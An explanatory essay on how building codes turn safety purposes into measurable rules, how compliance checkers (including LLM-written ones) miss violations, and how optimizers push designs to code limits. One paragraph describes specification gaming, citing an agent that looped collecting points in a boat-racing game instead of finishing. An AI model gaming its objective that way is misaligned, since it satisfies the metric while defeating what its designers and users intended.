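# Building codes as specifications: how optimized designs can meet the letter of a code and defeat its purpose

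## What does a building code specify?

A building code is a set of legal rules for constructing or altering buildings. It covers subjects such as structural strength, escape from fire, damp, access, plumbing and energy use. The rules set a minimum standard, which owners may exceed. Their aims are uncontroversial: buildings should stay up, people should be able to get out if there is a fire, and living in a building should not make anyone ill. It is much harder to turn those aims into rules that designers can follow and officials can check, and much of building law is an attempt to do so.

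New Zealand has a single national code. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) reviews it and publishes documents on how to meet it. Most city and district councils act as "building consent authorities", which approve plans, inspect the work and certify the finished building. MBIE's *How the Building Code works* explains that the code applies to all building work, including small jobs that need no consent.

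In the United States, by contrast, a private association called the International Code Council publishes a model code, the International Building Code, which becomes law only where a state or city adopts it. Proposals to change the model code's exit rules go to a committee. The International Code Council's *2024 Group A* (2024) lists the committee's chair as a representative of the National Association of State Fire Marshals. Local governments then edit what they adopt. Chicago's version, in American Legal Publishing's *Exit access travel distance*, adopts the model section on walking distance to exits with three changes, one of which deletes an exception.

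Zoning is a separate branch of law that governs the use, height and bulk of buildings on a piece of land and their distance from the street. A zoning rule may forbid a ten-storey hotel on a street of houses even if the hotel would satisfy the building code. According to MBIE's *New Zealand Building Code Handbook* (2014), the country's Building Act does not cover planning, which falls mainly under the Resource Management Act. A building's use also affects what the building code requires, because sleeping guests and parked cars call for different fire precautions, but the code does not determine whether that use is allowed on the site.

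### The layers of a performance-based code

New Zealand's building code is performance-based, meaning that it specifies how a finished building must perform but not how to achieve that performance. Each subject has an objective, a functional requirement and performance criteria. The ways of showing that a design complies form a further level below these, outside the code itself. Rules on escape from fire appear at every level.

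The objective in New Zealand Legislation's *Building Regulations 1992* (1992) is to "safeguard people from an unacceptable risk of injury or illness caused by fire". This is the purpose of the fire rules, or close to it, but nobody can measure it directly.

The functional requirement states what the building must do to meet the goal. The building's means of escape must ensure a low probability that occupants are unreasonably delayed in reaching a place of safety, and that they do not suffer injury or illness as a result. Deciding what counts as "low" or "unreasonably" still requires judgment.

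Numbers arrive with the performance criteria. Occupants must be able to reach a place of safety without meeting any of these conditions:

- a fractional effective dose of carbon monoxide above 0.3, where a dose of 1 would leave a person of average susceptibility unable to escape;
- a fractional effective dose of heat above 0.3;
- smoke so thick that visibility falls below 10 metres, or below 5 metres in a room of less than 100 square metres.

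Other clauses give no figures. The clause on structure, for example, requires a "low probability" of collapse throughout the building's life.

A designer then has to show that a building will meet the criteria. The easiest way is to use an acceptable solution, a prescriptive recipe that the authority must treat as meeting the code. A verification method is a prescribed test or calculation with the same legal force. Anything else is an alternative solution, for which MBIE's *Different ways to comply with the Building Code* says the designer must supply enough evidence to satisfy the authority "on reasonable grounds". Designers mostly choose acceptable solutions. Simpli's *Alternative Solution Guidance* says this is because the authority has no discretion to refuse them.

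The recipes do not cover every building. MBIE's *C Protection from Fire Acceptable Solution C/AS2* (2025), which covers most buildings other than houses, excludes prisons and buildings with atriums or more than 20 storeys. Designers of those buildings have to use calculations instead. Australia's National Construction Code has much the same structure, with an objective, a "functional statement" and a "performance requirement" for each subject. *NCC 2019 Volume Two Amendment 1* (2019), from the Australian Building Codes Board (ABCB), sets these out for safe movement.

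Each more specific version of the requirement is easier to check but a little further from the goal. An official can verify a distance in metres, but that distance is a proxy for what the public wants, which is for nobody to die. A proxy is a measurable feature that a rule uses in place of its purpose.

### Two ways to write an exit rule

A prescriptive rule specifies a feature of the building. Washington State's version of the model code limits the walk to an exit in an office building to 200 feet (61 metres) without sprinklers and 300 feet with them (Washington Administrative Code, *Exit access travel distance*, 2022). New Zealand's C/AS2 sets the limit for offices at 60 metres without automatic fire detection, rising to 150 metres with the most protective combination of sprinklers and smoke detectors.

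The two limits are less alike than they look, because the American limit applies to the distance to the nearest exit, while the New Zealand limit must be met for at least two exits on any floor that needs two escape routes. Even a maximum length, the simplest kind of rule, needs detailed instructions if two people are to get the same answer. Under C/AS2, the measurement starts no more than a metre from the most remote point of the room, goes around the furniture, and counts a straight stair at 1.2 times its length on plan and a ladder at three times its height.

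A performance-based rule fixes a result. For escape, the usual form compares two times. The available safe egress time (ASET) runs from ignition until conditions in a given space become too dangerous. The required safe egress time (RSET) is how long people need to get out, and it has four main parts:

RSET = detection time + notification time + pre-travel time + travel time

A design passes if the available safe egress time (ASET) is greater than the required safe egress time (RSET), a condition that ABCB's *NCC 2019 Volume One* (2019) states explicitly. To find ASET, an engineer models the fire and calculates when smoke, heat or toxic gas two metres above the floor first crosses a limit. RSET is the evacuation time, including the pre-travel time people spend on things like finishing a phone call or looking for a coat before they start to leave.

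New Zealand's procedure for this is MBIE's *C Protection from Fire Verification Method C/VM2* (2025). It sets ten scenarios, including a fire that blocks an exit, a smouldering fire, and a "robustness check" that allows for the failure of a safety system. Only a few require the comparison of times, and a designer can satisfy many of the others by inspection or by adding a feature such as smoke detection. The design must pass all ten, so the engineer revises and retests it until it does. The method also fixes the inputs. An engineer who varies them is proposing an alternative solution instead of using the verification method, which requires more evidence.

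The time-based rule is attractive because it can accept a 250-foot walk if the smoke is slow enough and reject a 100-foot walk if it is not. But this performance-based rule still relies on proxies for its purpose, such as the ten-metre visibility limit. The *Justify Clause C4.4 Discussion Document* on New Zealand's fire clauses points out that poor visibility does not injure people directly, but delays them so that smoke and heat can harm them. New Zealand's code drops the visibility limit, along with the heat limit, for sprinklered spaces where a fire cannot expose more than 1,000 people. Yet according to the Australian code, visibility is generally the first limit that a modelled fire crosses, so it often determines whether a design passes.

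The laws of Hammurabi, king of Babylon in the eighteenth century BC, include an old performance-based rule with no proxy. They contain no requirements about walls or timber. If a house collapsed and killed its owner, the builder was to die. If the collapse destroyed property, he had to replace the property and rebuild the house at his own expense, according to the translation in *Building Codes Where Strict In 1772 BCE* (2014), from Mount Royal University's Facilities Management Department. *Avoiding the Death Penalty in Performance-Based Design*, from the law firm Taft, calls this the first known building code and a performance-based one.

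Hammurabi's rule judges a builder by whether the house falls down, so it is almost impossible to satisfy the rule while defeating its purpose. But that test comes too late to protect the people inside. A modern authority has to decide whether to approve a building before anyone moves in, so it must rely on a prediction of how the building will perform. A wrong prediction can stay hidden for years, as happened with New Zealand's leaky buildings.

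Most codes combine performance and prescriptive rules. New Zealand's sets performance criteria and provides prescriptive recipes for meeting them. The American model code starts from prescriptive rules, but the 2024 edition accepts performance-based alternatives that comply with a companion performance code, except for structural materials and designs, according to the International Code Council's *2024 IBC Significant Changes* (2023).

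### Three sets of designs

To show how a rule can fail to match its purpose, let G be the set of designs that serve the purpose, R the set that the text of the rule permits, and C the set that the checker passes. The checker may be a council officer with a scale ruler or a compliance checker, which is software that decides whether a digital model of a building meets a rule. If the rule matched its purpose exactly and the checker made no mistakes, G, R and C would be the same set.

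A design in R but not in G is a case of literal compliance, because it meets the text of the code but defeats its purpose. A design in G but not in R would serve the purpose, but the rule is too strict and forbids it. A design in C but not in R breaks the rule but is approved because the checker made an error.

The exit rule can produce all of these. Suppose a code's only requirement is that nobody in an office without sprinklers should have to walk more than 200 feet to the nearest exit. Its purpose is to get everyone out before the fire makes the route deadly. Suppose also that in every building, people start towards the door 90 seconds after ignition and walk at 4 feet per second. The four floors below are invented.

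| Floor | Longest walk | Time needed | Time available | In G? | In R? | In C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary office | 120 ft | 120 s | 240 s | yes | yes | yes |
| Crowded call centre | 190 ft | about 390 s | 240 s | no | yes | yes |
| High-ceilinged studio | 240 ft | 150 s | 600 s | yes | no | no |
| Office with a long partition | 280 ft | 160 s | 140 s | no | no | yes |

The call centre meets the letter of the code but is unsafe. It holds 300 people and has one door. The floor complies with the code because everyone is within 200 feet of that door. But only one person per second can get through, so the queue takes five minutes to clear, and the smoke arrives after four. The rule limits the distance to the door and doesn't account for the queue.

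Real codes deal with this floor by adding rules. C/AS2 requires at least two escape routes from almost every occupied space, and 7 millimetres of route width per person on the level, which comes to 2.1 metres for 300 people. In a space without sprinklers, that width must remain available even if fire blocks the widest route. Each added rule removes some bad designs from R, but it is also another proxy that some bad designs can satisfy.

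In the studio, 20 people work under a 40-foot ceiling. Smoke takes ten minutes to fill the space down to head height, and they need only two and a half to get out. The floor is far safer than the ordinary office, but the rule forbids it because the walk to an exit is 40 feet over the limit. Code writers know about such cases. The American limit for sprinklered buildings was typically 200 feet in 1994, with up to 400 feet for buildings that made or stored noncombustible goods and had vents to release smoke and heat, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *The IBC’s modification to exit access travel distance*. In 1997 the code's writers extended the longer limit to all warehouses and factories with sprinklers and vents. A limit that can double in this way is a judgment about typical buildings, and it will always forbid some good ones.

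On the last floor, a full-height partition stands between the farthest desk and the door. The checker draws a straight line between them, gets 160 feet and passes the design. People have to walk around the partition, and their route is 280 feet. The extra distance means they get out twenty seconds too late instead of with ten seconds to spare. Human checkers make this kind of mistake as well as software. *Automated Building Code Compliance Checking* (Dimyadi and Amor, 2013) describes manual checking as laborious, costly and error-prone. A checker can also wrongly reject a design that the text permits, which delays the applicant and causes an argument but does not put anybody in danger.

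The call centre and the partitioned office are both dangerous and both get approved, but they need different remedies. A better checker would catch the partition without a change to the law. The call centre complies with the code, so even a perfectly accurate checker would pass it. Someone has to change the rule or give an official the power to reject a design that complies with it.

The boundary of G is also less clear than that of R, which is fairly sharp at 200 feet, because G depends on what counts as an "unacceptable risk", and to whom. *Housing design for safe evacuation* (2025), an article in the New Zealand building magazine *Build*, argues that easy evacuation for everyone probably means going beyond the code, and notes that the country could have 200,000 people aged 85 or over by 2040. Some floors that serve the purpose for office workers don't serve it for old people, who walk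 more slowly. Disputes about whether a design defeats a rule's purpose are often about where G ends.

### Why a regulator may accept an imperfect rule

Legal philosophers have names for the mismatches between R and G. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on laws for new technologies, takes them from Frederick Schauer's 1991 work. An over-inclusive rule prohibits things that a perfectly drafted rule would allow, and an under-inclusive rule allows things that a perfectly drafted rule would prohibit. "Inclusive" refers to what the rule forbids, not to the designs it permits. Most rules are both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. The 200-foot limit, for example, is over-inclusive because it forbids the studio and under-inclusive because it allows the call centre.

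Schauer uses the speed limit as an example. The purpose of "Speed Limit 55" is safe driving, but the limit forbids some safe driving above 55 miles per hour and allows some dangerous driving below it. A sign that read "drive safely" would make neither error. The number is still the better rule in many settings, because drivers can follow it by checking the speedometer, police can enforce it consistently, and nobody has to argue at the roadside about what was safe on that road in that weather.

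The same reasoning holds for exits. An official can measure 200 feet on a plan in a few minutes. C/VM2, by contrast, is meant for professional fire engineers proficient in modelling fires, and a council that receives their analysis needs somebody able to judge it. Taft's account of American practice similarly concludes that governments keep prescriptive codes because they are easy to enforce. A regulator choosing between the rules has to weigh the harm from bad designs that the text allows, the value of good designs that it blocks, and the work of deciding each case on its merits. If nearly all offices resemble the ordinary one in the table, the first two are small and the crude rule is the better choice.

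Regulators sometimes knowingly adopt an imperfect test because they cannot offer designers a better one. The Australian regulator acknowledges this in the fire safety verification method of ABCB's *NCC 2019 Volume Two Amendment 1* (2019). Ideally, a full probabilistic risk assessment would establish whether a design was safe, but the method does not include the tools and data for one. It therefore permits the simpler comparison of available and required time, with some additional checks.

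This defence of proxies assumes that few of the designs people submit will fall in the gap between R and G. If so, even a large gap may do little harm, but the number of designs that fall in it depends partly on the rule. Consulting-Specifying Engineer reports that warehouses with large undivided floors became common after the 1997 change to the warehouse limit. A typical one was 600 to 700 feet wide, and later many were more than 1,000 feet long. These buildings were legal, and this history does not show that they were unsafe. It does show that designers moved towards the new limit after the change, which a regulator who counted only the warehouses of 1994 would have missed.

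Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, occurs when an AI system satisfies its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. In the terms above, the system's output lies in R, or only in C, but outside G. For example, OpenAI researchers rewarded an agent for points in a boat-racing game, and it drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

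## How does software check a design against a code?

The office with the long partition passed because its checker measured a straight line, when the rule was meant to limit walking distance. Software can make this kind of mistake at any step from interpreting the written clause to deciding whether a particular door or ramp complies.

Compliance-checking software reads a building information model (BIM), a digital model in which every wall, door and room is an object with a shape and a list of properties. Designers often export the model in an open format called Industry Foundation Classes (IFC), which gives each object its own identifier, so the software can report which door is too narrow. *Automatic rule-based checking of building designs* (Eastman, Lee and colleagues, 2009) surveyed five large industrial systems that worked on IFC models and divided the job into four steps that researchers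 still use: interpret the rule, prepare the model, run the check and report the result.

### From clause to report

Interpretation means turning a sentence of law into something a computer can evaluate. Solihin and Eastman (2016) report in *A Knowledge Representation Approach in BIM Rule Requirement Analysis* that it took up to 30% of the time needed to implement a rule in CORENET ePlanCheck, Singapore's national plan-checking system. Much of a rule's meaning is unwritten knowledge that officers build up over years of cases, and different officers read the same rule differently. The programmers usually don't help interpret the rules and have to work from someone else's notes.

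Hjelseth and Nisbet (2011), in *Capturing Normative Constraints by Use of the Semantic Mark-up RASE Methodology*, proposed a more orderly way to do this. A person marks phrases in the code with four tags: requirement, applicability (which narrows what the rule covers), selection (which widens it to several alternatives) and exception. In one example, a Norwegian clause limits the slope of paths leading to a building to 1:20, or 1:12 for stretches of less than 3 metres. "Access route" is tagged as applicability, "pedestrians" and "wheelchair users" as selections, the 1:20 limit as a requirement, and the sentence about short stretches as an exception. Each tagged phrase then becomes a test with an object, a property, a comparison and a target value, such as "ramp, length, less than, 3 m".

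The result is strict logic, which a design can satisfy in ways a human reader might not consider. In Hjelseth and Nisbet's translation of the tagged clause back into prose, a path complies if it meets the limits or if it is not an access route. A steep path therefore passes if whoever built the model forgot to label it as an access route. The same clause forbids obstacles that reduce the path's clear width of 1.8 metres. The tagged version turns this into a property called "obstructed", which must be false, but somebody still has to work out whether the path is obstructed. Solihin and Eastman point out that RASE captures the structure of a rule, but another method has to define and run the check.

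Model preparation supplies the facts the check needs. A person recognizes a long, thin room with doors on both sides as a corridor, but software needs a label. Researchers call adding these labels semantic enrichment. Some programs do it by matching room names against a list of patterns, which fails when an architect uses a name that matches none of the patterns.

A check may simply compare two numbers, or it may require a long calculation. Most checkers are deterministic, so the same building model always gets the same answer. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Building Code Review*, kept that property while adding a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Their LLM agent reads a question, such as how much lighting power a 500-square-metre bank may use, and passes the floor area and building type to COMcheck, the US Department of Energy's own checker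 for energy rules, which calculates the answer (3,019 watts).

Unit conversion at the handover can still cause small errors. The energy standard sets a threshold of 25,000 square feet in its American edition and 2,300 square metres in its metric edition, although the exact equivalent is about 2,323. This agent converts areas to square feet, so it would place a building of 2,310 square metres under the American threshold even though the building is over the metric one.

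In *Parametric Modelling in Construction*, Warren describes a case in which the way software reported its results changed the outcome of a check. English guidance recommends corridors 1.8 metres wide but allows 1.2 metres if there are passing places. Warren encoded this as two logically equivalent chains of tests in Solibri, a widely used commercial checker. The two versions gave different results because Solibri reported only the last condition that the corridor passed. Careful testing of the rule would have caught the problem, but most of the 92 people in the industry whom Warren surveyed had either a voluntary system for validating new rules or none at all. The sample is too small to show more than a tendency.

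Warren also repeats a warning from Eastman and colleagues that the biggest challenge is detecting violations that a rule fails to flag. When a checker raises a false alarm, somebody looks at the flagged item and finds nothing wrong, but a missed violation does not appear in the report. The design is then in C, the set that the checker passes, but not in R, the set that the rule permits. Running more designs through the same checker makes it more likely that one will pass with a missed violation.

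### Four classes of rule

Some rules are much harder for software to check than others. In 2015 Solihin and Eastman sorted rules into four classes of increasing complexity. The examples below for classes 1 to 3 come from *Assessing the Viability of LLM Agents for Generating Reusable Compliance Checking Functions* (Fuchs, Hellin and Borrmann, 2026).

- Class 1 rules need only data that the model states explicitly. A floor slab must be between 0.30 and 1.0 metres thick.
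- Class 2 rules need simple values that the software derives from the data. A room of 50 square metres or more must have at least two doors, so the software has to work out which doors open into which room and count them.
- Class 3 rules need the software to construct something that is not in the model. A wheelchair user needs a clear circle at least 1,525 millimetres across in which to turn, and the software has to find out whether such a circle fits.
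- Class 4 rules need a "proof of solution", meaning that the designer has to demonstrate that the design works. New Zealand's requirement that people can escape before smoke and heat overcome them appears to belong here, since the evidence for it is a fire model and an evacuation calculation.

A rule's class also depends on what information the model includes. If the designer leaves out a slab's thickness, the software has to measure it from the slab's shape, and a class 1 rule about thickness moves into a harder class.

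### Letting a language model write the checker

Programmers have traditionally written these checks by hand. Solibri offers templates with adjustable settings, but other checks require custom programming, and users can't see how the built-in rules work. An LLM that could read a clause and write the checking code would save much of this work. Two studies from July 2026 tested how well LLMs can do this.

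Fuchs and colleagues gave an LLM agent 16 rules, one at a time, and asked it to write a short program for each that would take any IFC model and list the objects that broke the rule. They split 12 building models into training, validation and test sets of four each. The agent could run its code on the training models and compare the output with the correct answers. The researchers withheld the validation answers so that the agent couldn't write the identifiers of the offending objects straight into the program. A second agent reviewed the validation results and gave the first a general hint about what had gone wrong. The researchers then used the test models to check how well the finished program worked on new buildings.

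The score was F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged objects that really break the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking objects that the program flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On the unseen buildings, for example, the program that checked stair riser height found all three objects that violated the rule but also flagged seven that complied. Its recall was 1, its precision 0.30 and its F1 0.46. Fuchs and colleagues pooled the counts from all the buildings in a group before calculating each rule's score, then averaged the scores across rules. Without pooling, a program gets a perfect score on a building with no violations if it flags nothing, which raises the average on the unseen buildings from 0.40 to 0.59.

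| Rules | Training models | Validation models | Unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 (3 rules) | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| Class 2 (7 rules) | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Class 3 (6 rules) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| All 16 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Surprisingly, the simplest rules (class 1) did worse than class 2 on the unseen buildings, mostly because of one rule. The program for checking slab thickness scored 1.00 on both the training models and validation, but found none of the three offending slabs in the test. It searched for the thickness under the property names used in the training models, while the test model stored it as *Dicke*, the German word for thickness. Without the slab rule, the class 1 average rises to about 0.57, the same as class 2.

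The LLM that wrote the program could very likely interpret *Dicke*, but once the program is written, a fixed piece of code does the checking without the LLM. Fuchs and colleagues chose this approach because fixed code gives repeatable answers that an engineer can inspect. The program got a perfect validation score, but none of the four validation buildings contained a slab that broke the rule, so a program that never flagged anything would have scored just as well.

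Other failures had similar causes. One stair's riser height was recorded as 0.55 metres in one property and 0.18 in another. The program for large rooms relied on recorded links between rooms and doors, which were incomplete or absent in some models, and it found only 4 of the 25 offending rooms. In class 3 the agent often replaced an exact shape with a crude box around it. The turning-circle rule did score 1.00 on the unseen buildings, and Fuchs and colleagues take this as a sign that geometry itself is not the obstacle. The evidence is thin, because those buildings contained only two violations, and in validation the same program found about one in twenty violations.

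All of these scores measure agreement with Solibri, because Fuchs and colleagues used it to produce the correct answers. Where the new program and Solibri disagree, either could be wrong about what the rule requires. One of the 16 rules forbids objects inside rooms where they do not belong, but Solibri's version also flags rooms that do not properly touch the floor slab beneath them. The agent had to guess this hidden condition from examples and scored 0.27 on the rule. Fuchs and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and call for tests with answers from several sources.

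### Experts instead of Solibri

In *ARCHER*, Anand, Tan and colleagues (2026) of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority present a system of the same name that gets LLMs to write checking programs. They tested it on ten requirements derived from real codes of practice, including the size of parking bays, the spacing of manholes along a sewer and the route from a room through a common corridor to an escape stair. The correct answers came from human experts, who wrote out the logic of each rule in plain language and labelled the relevant objects in two design models per requirement, one for training and one for testing.

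The study compared six set-ups. In the first and simplest, the LLM received only the requirement and had to judge its own code. In the second, it could run the code on the training model, and in the third, it was also shown how well the output matched the experts' labels. The fourth added a planning stage. The last two split the work among a planner, a generator that writes the code and an evaluator that tests it. One of these used another LLM to choose which of the three to call. The other, ARCHER, ran them in a fixed loop for up to 30 rounds and stopped early if the code matched every training label.

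Average accuracy across four LLMs rose from 0.47 in the simplest set-up to 0.85 with ARCHER. The best LLM, GPT-5.5, reached 0.976 at an average cost of $4.59 per requirement, excluding the experts' time. The weakest, a compressed model that can run on a single desktop machine, reached only 0.56. More feedback did not always help. When the weakest model worked alone, its accuracy fell from 0.48 to 0.17 once it began to receive scores against the experts' labels.

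ARCHER's accuracy of 0.976 is not directly comparable with the 0.40 of Fuchs and colleagues, which is an F1 score. ARCHER's accuracy is the share of objects with matching labels, out of all the objects that either the program or the experts labelled. Correctly passing a sound object therefore counts as a success in ARCHER's accuracy but is not counted in F1. If 10 of a car park's 100 bays are too small, a useless program that passes all 100 has an accuracy of 0.90 and an F1 of zero.

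The tasks also differed in difficulty. ARCHER's programs started from an expert's account of the rule's logic, while the agent in the other study had to infer some of Solibri's conditions from examples. Each ARCHER test model was a variation on its training model, with different dimensions and, for most requirements, a few deliberately awkward cases. The other study used separate buildings with different modelling habits, which is where *Dicke* came from. Anand and colleagues also report the best version of the program from each run, chosen by its agreement with the experts on the test model. A user with a new building would have no expert labels to choose by, so the published scores are probably somewhat too high.

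ARCHER's results suggest that an LLM can write a good checker when experts have spelled out the rule and the building models follow familiar conventions. This is compatible with the results of Fuchs and colleagues, which show how easily such a program can fail when the conventions change. *Integrating Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs for Adaptive Design Review* (Alnuzha and Bloch, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that found the same divide between simple and spatial rules. An LLM wrote new rules in 20 trials, succeeding every time when the rule concerned a stated property but only 20 to 60% of the time when it involved spatial reasoning.

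### Four ways to measure a parking bay

Better programming would fix many of these errors. Anand and colleagues use a parking bay to show a problem that goes deeper. The rule is that each bay must be 2.4 metres wide and 4.8 metres long, which is about as plain as a prescriptive rule can be. But it does not specify how to measure the bay, and there are at least four reasonable methods:

- read the width and length from the bay's properties;
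- read the properties, and measure the shape only if they are missing;
- project the shape onto the ground and measure its outline;
- draw the smallest rectangle that encloses the bay and measure that.

Designers may draw a parking bay as a solid block or just as painted lines, with or without dimensions attached. Which checking method works depends on how the bay is drawn.

| Bay in the model | Properties only | Properties, then shape | Outline on the ground | Smallest rectangle |
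|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular, with correct properties | right | right | right | right |
| Properties out of date | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| Painted lines that enclose no area | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| Slanted or irregular | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| A column intrudes on the clear width | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

A parking bay's recorded dimensions go out of date when someone resizes the bay without updating them. A bay drawn only as painted lines has no area to project, so software can't measure it that way. A slanted bay's bounding rectangle is larger than the bay itself, so measuring the rectangle can make a narrow bay look wide enough.

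All four methods fail on the last row. Suppose a column projects 0.3 metres into a bay of the minimum width. A driver can use only 2.1 metres, but every method returns 2.4 because it measures the bay and ignores what stands in it. An expert who knows that the rule's purpose is to fit a car would reject that answer, though it is defensible because the rule gives the width of a bay and does not mention columns. Since the text leaves open whether to subtract the column, whoever chooses the measuring method decides, probably without noticing.

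A more precise rule would help, but it would have to define things like minimum-area bounding boxes. Anand and colleagues point out that the experts who know a rule's purpose often cannot read such definitions, and the programmers who can may not know which definition serves that purpose.

They also argue that no checker can escape this entirely. A checking program is a finite combination of operations, such as projecting a shape or testing a distance. The purpose of a rule concerns what people can do in the space, such as whether someone can get past, and doesn't depend on how a designer draws the building. But a designer can draw the same physical layout in unlimited ways, so a fixed procedure gives the right answer for only some of the possible models. Extending it to one more layout lets it handle more models, but still not all of them.

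This argument is incomplete as a proof, because a fixed procedure can handle an unlimited number of inputs, as long multiplication does for every pair of whole numbers. The conclusion is still plausible for buildings, because nobody has a complete geometric definition of "unobstructed" and designers keep finding new ways to model things. An authority can restrict how buildings are modelled. Singapore's IFC-SG standard specifies exactly what information a model must contain, and software can test whether a file complies. Fuchs and colleagues note that this moves the burden onto the people who build the models. Such a standard could prevent the problem with *Dicke*, but not the one with the column, which breaks no modelling convention.

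ARCHER lets the program leave a case undecided. Each object gets one of five labels. PASS, FAIL and NA (exempt from the rule) are verdicts. ALERT means the model needs correcting, for example because a bay has an unrecognised type. MANUAL_CHECK sends the case to a person. In the parking rule, a bay that measures 10 metres or more in either direction gets this label because it is more likely to be a modelling mistake than a real bay. Another rule requires doors to have a clear height of at least 2 metres. One test case is an arched door that is 1.84 metres high where the arch begins and 2.28 metres high at its peak. Whether it complies depends on where one measures, so the correct label is MANUAL_CHECK.

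The ALERT label addresses a weakness in many checkers, which treat missing information as a pass or a violation. A checker applying the tagged Norwegian clause passes a steep path that nobody labelled. Alnuzha and Bloch describe another LLM-based system from 2026, tested on 130 clauses of Norway's building regulations, that makes the opposite error. It does not distinguish missing data from a violation, so its user cannot tell whether to change the design or supply the missing data.

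MANUAL_CHECK, however, flags only the cases that someone foresaw and wrote into the rule's logic, such as very large bays. The bay with the column is of ordinary size, so unless an expert also thought about columns beforehand, the program will measure 2.4 metres and pass it.

### Clauses that software leaves out

Many clauses, unlike those on parking bays and slabs, involve no dimensions, and neither study from July 2026 shows much about checking them. Fuchs and colleagues tested no class 4 rules, and the ARCHER requirements concern sizes, positions and connections. Wan and colleagues list performance-based rules among the field's unsolved problems, because encoding them often takes manual work.

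Hjelseth and Li (2021), in *Use of “Reasoner” for automated building code compliance assessment*, report an earlier study by Hjelseth, which found that 43% of the international accessibility standard ISO 21542 could not be converted directly into computable rules. Software could process up to 83% of the standard with methods for spotting patterns in the wording, but the rest still needed an expert. Hjelseth and Li also quote a New Zealand provision that requires accessible routes to offer "direct access" to a building's principal entrance, but only "where practical". A program would need definitions of "direct", "principal" and "practical", and the building model may not even show what each room is for.

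Programmers often handle a vague requirement by picking a number. Hjelseth and Li give the example of "close to parking", which becomes 20 metres in the program. The software can then run the check, but it is applying a prescriptive rule that no legislator adopted, and a user who sees only the verdict may not know that the number exists. Official numbers can be arbitrary too. Sweden requires ramps to be usable by people with limited mobility and sets a maximum slope of 1:12. Norway sets 1:20 and allows 1:12 only for stretches of up to 3 metres. A ramp can meet either limit and still be too slippery or too narrow for the person using it.

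Their alternative is a program called ASP4BIM, which reasons from facts, general rules and constraints. It can make assumptions where the model lacks information and withdraw them if new information contradicts them. If the model does not record which way a door opens, for instance, the program tests both possibilities and discards any that conflict with a constraint, such as a ban on fire exits that open inwards. A check can pass, fail or end in "undetermined" if the program can prove neither answer.

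ASP4BIM links each vague term to a measurement and records the research behind it. To check a requirement that bathrooms be private, for example, it calculates the area from which someone could see a given bathroom fixture. The limit on how far a person can see comes from a cited study, which the user can replace. The area is still a proxy for privacy, but an official can trace where it came from and dispute it. Hjelseth and Li report that the program runs fast enough for large buildings, but not how often its results match experts' judgments, which matters more for a clause about privacy than for one about width.

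Dimyadi and Amor, who described manual checking as laborious and error-prone, took a different approach by keeping people in the process. Their framework treats a compliance audit as a series of steps. Software looks up the relevant rules and retrieves data from the model wherever it can. Where a rule needs judgment or a separate analysis, a person or another program supplies the result and the audit continues. This approach suits the comparison of available and required escape time. Software can collect the room sizes and compare the final figures, but someone with the right training still has to decide whether the simulated fire was realistic.

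## What changes when an optimizer looks for the cheapest design that passes?

People usually run a compliance checker on a few designs, each drawn for a client who wants more from a building than a pass. An optimizer, which is any process that searches many designs for the best score among those that pass, may run the same checker thousands of times. In its simplest form the problem is:

minimize cost(x) over all designs x in C

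The optimization problem refers only to the designs the checker passes (C), not to those the rule's text permits (R) or those that serve the rule's purpose (G). For a structure, C is usually defined by a list of limits, such as "the force in this column divided by its strength must not exceed 1". The slack in a check is the margin by which the design satisfies the limit.

In the cheapest design that passes, at least one check must bind, meaning that it has no slack left. If every check had slack, a designer could shave a little steel off one member, and the design would still pass and cost less. The same argument applies to each part that a designer can thin separately, so in a structure with ten separately sized members, all ten will typically end up at some limit. Exceptions arise because steel comes in standard sizes and because some extra material pays for itself, as insulation can by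 cutting heating bills.

Ferrari and Sigmund (2025), in *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames*, used software to choose the thickness of 1,504 possible bars in a tall column, making it as stiff as possible with a limited amount of material. When they set no requirement for buckling, a sudden sideways failure under compression, the finished truss would buckle at less than a sixth of the load that the starting design could carry. When they required the truss to match the starting design's buckling load, which was 6.942 times a reference load, the software returned a truss with a buckling load of 6.942, leaving no margin above the requirement. This truss was only 2% less stiff than the one designed without the requirement, which had lost most of its buckling strength in exchange for that 2%.

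In ordinary practice, engineers make many parts of a building stronger than the code requires. For example, an engineer may size the most heavily loaded beam on a floor and order the same beam for the whole floor, even though most of them could be weaker and still meet the code, because identical beams are simpler to buy and harder to mix up on site. This wastes steel and adds carbon emissions, which is a good reason to optimize. But the extra strength also helped make buildings safe, and regulators learned from those buildings that their rules worked.

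### Ten members at the limit

Structural engineers often express safety as a reliability index, β, where a higher value means a lower probability of failure. If a member's safety margin follows a normal distribution, β = 3 corresponds to a failure probability of 0.00135 and β = 4 to 0.0000317.

Take a code that requires β of at least 3 for every member, and a structure of ten members that fail independently. They are in series, like the links of a chain, so the structure collapses if any one of them fails. In ordinary practice, one heavily loaded member might have β = 3 and the other nine β = 4. The probability that the structure fails is then:

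1 − (1 − 0.00135) × (1 − 0.0000317)⁹ ≈ 0.0016

An optimizer trims the nine stronger members until they too have β = 3:

1 − (1 − 0.00135)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0134

The optimized structure is about eight times as likely to fail, although every member still passes. All ten members would need a β of about 3.6 to restore the original failure probability. Checking one member at a time cannot detect the change because it does not account for how many other members are also at the limit.

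The factor of eight depends on the members failing independently. Moses (1970), who studied the optimum design of trusses on a weakest-link basis, pointed out that the same loading affects different members, so their failures are correlated. If all ten members always failed together, both versions of the structure would have a failure probability of 0.00135, and the trimming would not increase the risk. Real structures lie between this case and full independence.

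It also depends on the series arrangement. If the other members can take over the load of one that breaks, a single failure need not bring the structure down. But optimization tends to remove this ability. Whiteside, Fairclough and Rigby (2025), in *A review & critique of optimal fail-safe structural design*, note that a truss optimized for a single fixed load is commonly "statically determinate", meaning it has just enough members to stand up. The load has no second path, so losing any member causes at least a partial collapse. Optimizing an ordinary building may therefore turn the series assumption from a poor description of it into a fairly good one.

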